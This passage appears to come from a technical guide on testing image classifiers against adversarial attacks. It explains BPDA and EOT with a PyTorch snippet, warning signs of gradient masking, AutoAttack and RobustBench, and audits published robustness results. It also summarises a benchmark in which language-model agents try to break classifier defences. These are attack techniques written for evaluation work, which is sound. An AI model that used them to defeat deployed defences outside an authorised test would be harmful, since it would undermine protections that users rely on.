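| 3 | (0.82, 0.68) | (0.8, 0.7) | −0.4 |

The second step makes no progress, and the third changes the class. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function in the forward pass, which made the attack much weaker or useless.

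Fine-tuned models in real products often have compression or rounding in front of them. A tester who wants to include that step can apply BPDA in PyTorch with one extra line:

```python
seen = x + (jpeg(x.detach()) - x).detach()
logits = net(seen)
```

The detach() method excludes a value from the gradient computation. The network therefore receives the compressed image, while the gradient passes back as if the image had not been compressed.

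Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. The resizing defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. A gradient computed for one combination may not help with the next. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack on many combinations as "computationally impossible".

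Instead of trying every random version, the attacker can draw a few at each step and average their gradients, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so ten draws reduce it by a factor of about three. Ten were enough against the defence that switches off parts of the network. Because a random model may misclassify an image once by chance, Athalye and colleagues also repeated the count with a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeded only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy with the random resizing defence still fell to 0%.

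Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in sequence. If each of 100 passes shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains. PixelDefend has this problem, and BPDA avoids it by skipping the whole sequence in the backward pass.

Another remedy is to search only among images that the defence would leave unchanged. For Defense-GAN, these are the images its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among them, so the defence would have failed if it reproduced images exactly. In practice it reproduces them imprecisely, which disrupted many of the attacker's changes. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

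### Results that should make a tester suspicious

Masking can be unintentional, so a tester can't rule it out from the model's description. Athalye and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues in their 2019 guidelines, list patterns in the results that suggest an attack has failed. In most of these patterns, one attack does worse than another that it should at least match.

Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks. PGD can reach every image that FGSM can, so if FGSM does more damage, PGD has probably got stuck. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that Sabre, a 2024 defence that filters images before classification, had higher reported accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence. A large unexplained difference from earlier work is also a warning sign. In Sabre's original tests, adversarial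 training had 30% accuracy at ε = 0.3, where the accepted figure is above 90%.

White-box attacks should beat attacks with less access, because a white-box attacker can also run any label-only or transfer attack. The original results for thermometer encoding showed the reverse. The white-box attack reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 80%, while adversarial images prepared on another network reduced it to 67%. Comparing attacks image by image is a more sensitive test. There should be very few images on which a gradient attack fails and a gradient-free one succeeds.

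Gradient attacks should also outperform random noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools the model where PGD did not, PGD has missed an adversarial example that was easy to find.

An attack should succeed more often as its budget ε grows, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With a large enough budget it should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. This is why the 23.2% that John and Behmanush recorded across budgets of up to 0.5 is suspicious.

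Other checks need only one attack. If doubling the number of steps noticeably changes the result, the attack had not finished. Repeating the attack on the network without its defence should bring accuracy close to zero. If it doesn't, the attack code or its settings are at fault.

Testers should also combine the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools images 4 to 8. Robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but only images 9 and 10 withstand both, so the correct combined figure is 20%.

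A model can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat five of the signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Randomness can hamper both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, so a comparison between them may look normal even when both are failing. Carlini and colleagues had warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy it.

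### Adaptive attacks

Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any test of a defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the finished defence. The attacker works out why existing attacks might fail and changes the loss, the gradient computation or the search accordingly. BPDA and EOT are tools for this. The attacker may know everything about the defence except the random values it draws during use.

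If the developer then changes the defence in response, the old results no longer count and the attacker can attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which a developer should not use for tuning. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

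Adaptive attacks were still needed after the 2018 study. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in a single 2020 paper. They also argued that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from the paper about it, because the paper describes the defence imperfectly.

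Simple image processing still looks protective until someone designs an attack for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested such defences for AI agents that work with web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but 8.3% against an attack that used BPDA through the compression. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attack averaged over two noise draws per step. The samples were small, but for each defence the confidence intervals under the two attacks do not overlap.

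The same paper notes that adaptive attacks have lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification. This defence follows the same idea as PixelDefend but uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The defence adds noise to the incoming image and has the model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear too. Its randomness and its long sequence of network passes are two of the sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified.

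### AutoAttack: a standard minimum test

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may design quite different ones. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss, and replaced both.

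Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, begins with a step size of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

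After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far. At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps have size 16/255. If only 12 of the first 22 steps increase the loss, APGD returns to its best image and continues with steps of 8/255. Large early steps explore the permitted range, and later, smaller ones refine the best result. APGD also adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous one's direction.

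The new loss deals with the problem behind defensive distillation, where very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides one gap between logits by another, which cancels the scale:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If a picture of a cat has logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "ship", the DLR loss is −(5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = −0.75. The table shows what happens when the logits change but the prediction doesn't. The margin in the third column is the gap that Carlini and Wagner's attack uses, with the sign set so that higher values are better for the attacker.

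| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.066 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 15, 12, 11 (10 added) | 0.066 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 500, 200, 100 (multiplied by 100) | 0 after rounding | −300 | −0.75 |

The loss stays between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when another class takes the lead.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best PGD variant and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered far more than the step-size rule.

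AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary, and it can work on some models with masked gradients.
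- Square Attack, the score-based random search, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models at about 8/255. They are the network from Mądry et al. and three 2020 defences, from Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. All figures are percentages.

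| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks nearly agree, and the gradient-free Square Attack does worse, as expected. On each of the other three, at least one attack fails badly. Testing Pang and colleagues' model with cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, when the true value is zero. On the last model, the Square Attack does better than every gradient-based attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

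The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack. For randomized models, Croce and Hein used a modified version that averages 20 gradients per step. In seven of nine such tests, it lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack needs adjusting for fine-tuned models with few classes. The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit and its targeted form uses the fourth-largest, so neither works for a two-class model, such as one that separates healthy tissue from diseased. Attacking nine wrong classes requires a model with at least ten classes. With fewer classes, the tester has to reduce the number of targets or switch to another loss, such as Carlini and Wagner's margin, and should report the change.

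Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it can still miss adversarial examples. For instance, it does not apply BPDA automatically, so a rounding step in front of the model would leave three of its four attacks without a useful gradient.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, applies AutoAttack to many models under the same conditions. Its main budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, both in ℓ∞. Models must generally have non-zero input gradients, give the same output every time, and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. These rules exclude the three sources of obfuscated gradients, which could cause AutoAttack to overestimate a model's robustness. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, since developers may tune new defences specifically to withstand AutoAttack.

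Before the leaderboard opened, the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a robust accuracy of 59.5%. The one ImageNet model they tested at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 27.6%.

A leaderboard score applies to one set of weights on one dataset, so a developer who fine-tunes a listed model has to test it again. Testers can also easily check their own code by running it on a listed model and comparing the result with the published score.

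### Language models that attack defences

Breaking a defence has usually required an expert, and AutoAdvExBench measures how well language models can do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 suitably varied defences with public code. Most of the code did not run, often because it depended on outdated software. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

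A language-model agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of them. The attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. This standard is lenient, since an attack could meet it even if the defence still classifies a third of the attacked images correctly.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the agent worked through four stages. The best model on real research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 implementations:

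| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| Carry out FGSM | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 11 |

The agent failed on most of the defences before it could attack them. It often could not get the code running. When the code did run, the usual obstacle was a step without a gradient, which BPDA is meant to solve. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. When an obfuscated gradient led PGD in the wrong direction, the agent never found the remedy. The attempts were cheap, however, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

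Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results in the version for the ICML conference in July 2025. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences, up from a best result of 21% in March, and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79% respectively. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the agents of late 2026 can do. An attacker who fails at first can also try again. Even at a success rate of 37%, a defence that has survived only off-the-shelf attacks may fall to an automated one costing a few dollars.

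## From 2019: how robust fine-tuned models prove to be

Fine-tuned models that never saw an adversarial example keep almost no accuracy under attack at the usual perturbation budgets, which leaves little to compare. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested three vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. The models' clean accuracy ranged from 87.26% to 96.26%, and 20-step PGD at 8/255 reduced all three to 0.00%. Higher accuracy under attack at these budgets requires a backbone that is already robust or adversarial training during fine-tuning. At much smaller budgets, ordinary fine-tuned models do differ in robustness, depending on the fine-tuning method and the length of training.

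### Robustness inherited from the backbone

In 2018, He and colleagues cast doubt on the value of pre-training by showing that networks trained from scratch often perform about as well as pre-trained ones. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that pre-training can improve robustness even where it leaves accuracy unchanged. They introduced adversarial pre-training, which trains the backbone on adversarial examples, and raised robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the previous best.

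Shafahi and colleagues tested whether robustness would carry over if the second stage used no adversarial examples. They took the ordinary ResNet-50 backbone that fell to 0.01% and one that they had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They retrained only the last layer of each on unaltered images, then attacked the resulting models with 20 steps of PGD at 5/255.

| Target dataset | Backbone training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
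|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 68.88% | 15.21% |

The robust backbone had kept roughly 27% accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget, so much of its robustness transferred to the new tasks. Adversarial training directly on the target images still gave about twice the robust accuracy of transfer, with 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100.

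To find out where an adversarially trained wide ResNet's robustness lay, Shafahi and colleagues divided the network into 17 blocks. They reset the last few blocks, retrained them on ordinary images and repeated the experiment with more blocks each time. Robustness held, and even rose slightly, when they retrained only the blocks nearest the output, but it dropped suddenly when they also retrained earlier ones. A developer who fully fine-tunes a robust backbone on ordinary images may therefore lose its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues reduced this loss with training methods designed to stop a network from forgetting an earlier task.

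Which method worked better also depended on the amount of data. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, the frozen robust backbone gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the more robust model but took about three times as much computation.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found that they do, but their main results concern clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training only a new last layer gave 95.50% accuracy with a robust backbone and 81.29% with an ordinary one. With full fine-tuning, the gap narrowed to 98.70% against 97.72%, and on several of their 12 datasets the gap disappeared. These figures are a good reason to consider a robust backbone, but they don't measure how well the fine-tuned model resists attack.

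They also seem to contradict the table above, where the robust backbone lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points. One likely reason is that Salman and colleagues trained backbones at several ℓ2 budgets and chose the best one for each dataset. The best budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that tasks with fine distinctions need a backbone that still responds to small details.

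### Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary backbones on PGD examples, comparing full fine-tuning, LoRA and their own method, SAFT. SAFT first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then trains only the 5% of weights with the largest totals in the network's main layers. The table gives percentages for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, under AutoAttack at 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

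| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26 | 0.00 | 86.10 | 0.00 | 80.94 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.04 | 41.16 | 64.14 | 22.58 | 58.82 | 14.92 |
| Adversarial, LoRA | 79.51 | 38.63 | 60.78 | 19.76 | 55.53 | 4.89 |
| Adversarial, SAFT | 82.55 | 41.61 | 62.60 | 21.80 | 54.40 | 14.34 |

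Full adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and about 22 on the other two datasets. The resulting robustness is modest by historical standards. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which had no pre-training, keeps 44.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, more than any version in the table. With MART, a training loss that puts more weight on misclassified images, full adversarial fine-tuning of the same transformer reached 44.73%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.91%.

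Wang and colleagues attribute LoRA's poor result on TinyImageNet to its low-rank updates, which may be unable to express the changes that robustness requires. But they list a single initial learning rate for all their training, and LoRA often needs a different one from full fine-tuning, so part of the gap may come from the learning rate. The evidence for SAFT's choice of weights is stronger. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 44.41% with SAFT, 25.36% when they chose the weights by their gradients on ordinary images, and 11.92% when they trained a random 5%. SAFT reduced peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB but took as long per step as full fine-tuning, because it still computes every gradient.

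*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares many more backbones, on smaller datasets. It covers 40 backbones, two training losses, three fine-tuning schedules and six datasets, or 1,440 combinations. The training sets range from 1,020 pictures of flowers to 6,922 pictures of cars. One loss is ordinary adversarial training, which uses only attacked images. The other, TRADES, is

L_CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

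where x′ is the attacked version of x. The cross-entropy term, L_CE, rewards correct answers on the clean image. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities change under attack. The study set β to 1, which gives the two terms equal weight.

Each model was tested on five kinds of image: unaltered images, images perturbed by ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and images with common corruptions such as blur and snow. Adding the five accuracies across all six datasets gives a score out of 30.

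| Schedule | Highest score | Pre-training of the top-ranked backbones |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | 19.79 | ordinary, on a large dataset |
| All weights, 5 epochs | 7.73 | adversarial |
| Last layer only, 50 epochs | 9.13 | adversarial |

Robust backbones took the top three places under both restricted schedules. With 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked only ninth. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with standard pre-training on ImageNet-22k, ranked first after fine-tuning with TRADES.

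The winner's lead may owe more to the size of its pre-training dataset than to the type of pre-training. It had learned from a much larger collection than the 1,000-class ImageNet used for all the robust backbones in the study. ConvNeXt-Base backbones pre-trained on the same 1,000 classes had almost equal scores with TRADES, 16.63 after robust pre-training and 16.42 after ordinary pre-training. The ranking therefore doesn't show that robust pre-training has become useless for long schedules.

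The absolute accuracies are probably too high. According to the study's appendix, the type of attack changes with each test image, so each image apparently faces only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and Hein's figures for Mądry and colleagues' network suggest the size of the error, since its accuracy averages 46.8% across the four separate attacks but is 44.0% under the worst attack for each image. An error of that size would leave large differences between models intact, but it could easily change the ranking of models with similar accuracies.

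Another proposal, which takes less compute, is to patch a fine-tuned model after someone finds a successful attack. In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA updates for traffic-sign classifiers and report up to 24.09% better accuracy on adversarial examples. However, they compute each training attack on the unpatched model, so they train the patch against a fixed set of images. The reported gain is evidence of robustness only if the tester also runs new attacks on the patched model, as a real attacker can.

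### Robust encoders used for many tasks

CLIP can classify images without training on the target task. Its image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and CLIP chooses the class whose written description has the most similar embedding. Making the encoder robust once could therefore protect many classifiers.

FARE, a 2024 method, fine-tunes the encoder without labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, FARE minimises

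max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

The new encoder should give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original gave the clean image. With large budgets, this training can damage the embeddings of clean images, especially in its early stages. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, added a limit on that damage:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ≤ ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖₂².

A smaller ρ keeps the new encoder closer to the original but leaves less room for robustness. A second, small network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image.

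The table gives average accuracy on 13 datasets that were not used in the new encoders' fine-tuning, which was done on ImageNet. The attacks were the two versions of APGD from AutoAttack. Both methods trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| LORE | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

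Robustness learned on ImageNet transfers to other tasks, but very unevenly. Under perturbations of up to 4/255, the LORE encoder kept 56.1% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as birds and ships. It kept only 2.8% when classifying car models and 0.6% when classifying aircraft types.

The PCAM dataset also inflates the averages. Its task is to detect cancer in tissue samples, and its two classes are equally common, so chance accuracy is 50%. The LORE encoder was 50.0% accurate on clean PCAM images and 48.4% accurate at 4/255. It lost little accuracy under attack because it was guessing, or giving nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, LORE's average at 4/255 falls from 22.5% to 20.3%, and FARE's falls from 18.2% to 15.9%. LORE still leads, but a tester should compare every robust accuracy with both clean accuracy and chance.

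The perturbation budget used in training also limits the protection. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt version of CLIP at 4/255 on 100 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 73.5% on clean images, 40.3% under attack at 4/255 and only 10.4% at 8/255.

### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune without adversarial training, and Li and colleagues followed such models step by step. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods, starting from a ViT-Base pre-trained on 14 million images in 21,843 classes. They attacked the models on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects), CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (breeds). For other changes to the images, they tested on a sixth dataset, DomainNet.

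The attack was PGD from Torchattacks, with a budget of 1/255 and 15 steps of 0.25/255. Together, the steps cover 3.75/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 2/255. Robustness was measured every 50 training steps at first and less often later, because much of the change happens before the end of the first epoch.

On Caltech-256, models trained with BitFit, LoRA, adapters or full fine-tuning reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, while clean accuracy stayed high.

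A stronger attack might lower both figures. Khodabandeh and colleagues used one at the same budget on a different model, the original CLIP encoder, and measured an average of 0.0%. The decline is harder to explain as a fault in the attack, because longer training tends to make a model more confident, which can weaken a PGD attack based on cross-entropy and make the later models look more robust.

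Li and colleagues suggest that the model first adapts the general features it learned in pre-training, then picks up details of the new dataset that predict the label but are easy to alter. The measurements fit this account but don't isolate the cause. A developer could save several checkpoints and test each one, since the last may be the most accurate but the least robust.

To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

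| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
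| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit comes first on the two CIFAR datasets, well ahead of Compacter. Compacter comes first on the other three, but it leads BitFit by only 0.01 on each, and the table gives no margins of error. Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks, while Compacter suits complex ones because it changes the signals around the attention layers. On this evidence, BitFit is the safer choice because it is first or a close second on all five datasets.

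The paper's text swaps some percentages between datasets. According to its table, BitFit's area is 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter's is 24% above the average on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above it on Stanford Dogs.

The table gives less support to the broader claim that methods working near the attention layers achieve a better balance than full fine-tuning or linear probing. On Caltech-256, LoRA and adapters rank below both full fine-tuning and linear probing. The three methods that train between 0.07% and 0.13% of the weights do best on Caltech-256 and CUB-200, but (IA)³ is near the bottom on CIFAR-10. No simple rule about which weights are trained, or how many, fits all five columns.

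The area summarises the best checkpoints during fine-tuning, not the model that a developer ends up with. How much accuracy is lost by using an early checkpoint depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy rose by its final two points, but on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robustness fell sharply while clean accuracy rose by its final ten.

Li and colleagues found no such trade-off when the changes to the images were not adversarial. They used DomainNet, which shows the same objects as photographs, sketches, paintings and other types of picture. When they fine-tuned on one type and tested on the rest, accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling steadily. Good accuracy on unfamiliar types of picture therefore can't replace an adversarial test.

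Training described as "adversarial" may not involve attacks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, use the word for training on blurred or noisy images. Fine-tuning on strongly blurred images raised accuracy on blurred test images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones.

### An error in the toy model

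Li and colleagues introduce their experiments with a small mathematical model. It predicts that training more weights makes a classifier more vulnerable, but this prediction depends on a mistake in the variance.

The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d weak features. Each feature equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so when η is small, each feature is only weakly correlated with the class. Before fine-tuning, the classifier gives each feature a weight of 1/d and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Fine-tuning adds 1/d to each of k weights.

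For an example of class +1, the average score after fine-tuning is η(d + k)/d. Li and colleagues give the variance as (d + k)/d². For 99% accuracy, the average score has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which leads to their bound:

η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k).

The bound falls as k grows, so training more weights would let a classifier reach 99% accuracy with weaker features, which an attacker can reverse with smaller changes. For instance, an attacker who shifts every feature by 2η against the true class flips the sign of the average score and cuts accuracy from 99% to 1%.

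The variance formula treats the k re-weighted features as k new ones with their own independent noise. But they are the same features, and doubling a feature's weight doubles its noise too. Each of these k features now has a weight of 2/d and contributes 4/d² to the variance, while each of the other d − k contributes 1/d². The total is

4k/d² + (d − k)/d² = (d + 3k)/d²,

and the bound becomes

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k).

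With 10,000 features, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Weights changed, k | Published bound on η | Corrected bound on η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 100 | 0.0232 | 0.0234 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

When k = d, the claimed effect disappears because fine-tuning has doubled every weight. This doubles every score and changes no prediction, so the classifier cannot have become easier to attack. For intermediate values of k, the corrected bound is slightly higher than before fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the published result.

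The dependence on d remains, because a classifier that combines more weak features can reach the same accuracy with a smaller η, and a smaller shift of every feature then defeats it. In the model, a larger d is assumed to represent a harder task. The measurements on real networks don't rely on this algebra.

### Checking a test of twelve fine-tuned models

John and Behmanush wanted to help researchers choose a robust pre-trained model. They fine-tuned ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. They tested each of the twelve models with FGSM, PGD and random noise, at ε between 0.001 and 0.5. For each model and type of perturbation, they report the highest and lowest accuracy over that range. The table shows these accuracies for six of the models, in percentages.

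| Model and dataset | Clean | Noise, highest | Noise, lowest | FGSM, lowest | PGD, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 51.15 | 40.32 | 23.02 | 23.20 |
| ResNet50, MNIST | 99.50 | 73.63 | 7.31 | 36.94 | 31.89 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 88.37 | 50.76 | 17.24 | 17.74 | 17.60 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 66.05 | 21.24 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 5.59 |
| DenseNet121, SVHN | 93.88 | 68.17 | 26.82 | 26.82 | 28.28 |
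| MobileNetV2, MNIST | 99.49 | 92.25 | 90.13 | 10.22 | 69.62 |

Several of these results match the known warning signs of a failed attack. For MobileNetV2 on MNIST, FGSM reduced accuracy to 10.22% and PGD only to 69.62%, although PGD should be the stronger attack. FGSM's lowest accuracy was below PGD's for seven of the twelve models. One possible cause is a fixed step size. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, move a colour value by at most 0.1, however large the perturbation budget.

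Random noise lowered DenseNet121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 about as much as PGD did, to a minimum of 17.24% compared with 17.60% for PGD. With ResNet50 on MNIST, noise lowered accuracy far more than both gradient attacks. Very strong noise can destroy an image, so low accuracy under noise isn't suspicious in itself, but a gradient attack with the same budget should still lower accuracy more.

Under noise, ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 51.15%, 41 points below its accuracy on clean images. That maximum should come from the weakest noise, ε = 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is about a quarter of one colour step and should barely affect accuracy. The highest accuracies under FGSM and PGD were similar, at 48.22% and 49.39%. Most of the loss may therefore come from a problem outside the attacks. Wrong normalisation, different resizing or a network left in training mode could each cause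 it.

DenseNet121 has the same lowest and highest accuracies under noise as under FGSM, to two decimal places, on both CIFAR-100 (4.79% and 21.24%) and SVHN (26.82% and 68.17%). Two unrelated methods would be unlikely to produce four such matches by chance. Someone may have copied the wrong rows, or the program may have run one attack under both names.

The size of the largest budget provides a separate check that needs no knowledge of the attack. If ε = 0.5 is an ℓ∞ budget and each colour value x lies between 0 and 1, the change

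δ = 0.5 − x,

is always within the budget and turns every test image the same flat grey. Since the model can give that grey image only one label, its true robust accuracy can't exceed the largest class's share of the test set, even with the best defence imaginable.

The table compares this ceiling with the lowest accuracy that John and Behmanush recorded under PGD.

| Dataset | Ceiling at ε = 0.5 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 |
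|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 17.60% | 14.35% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 5.59% | 4.10% | 6.53% |
| MNIST | 11.4% | 21.23% | 69.62% | 31.89% |
| SVHN | 19.6% | 28.28% | 22.80% | 34.18% |

All twelve PGD results and eleven of the twelve FGSM results are above the ceiling. The exception is FGSM against MobileNetV2 on MNIST. On this reading of ε, the attacks did worse in those 23 cases than turning every image grey without using the model.

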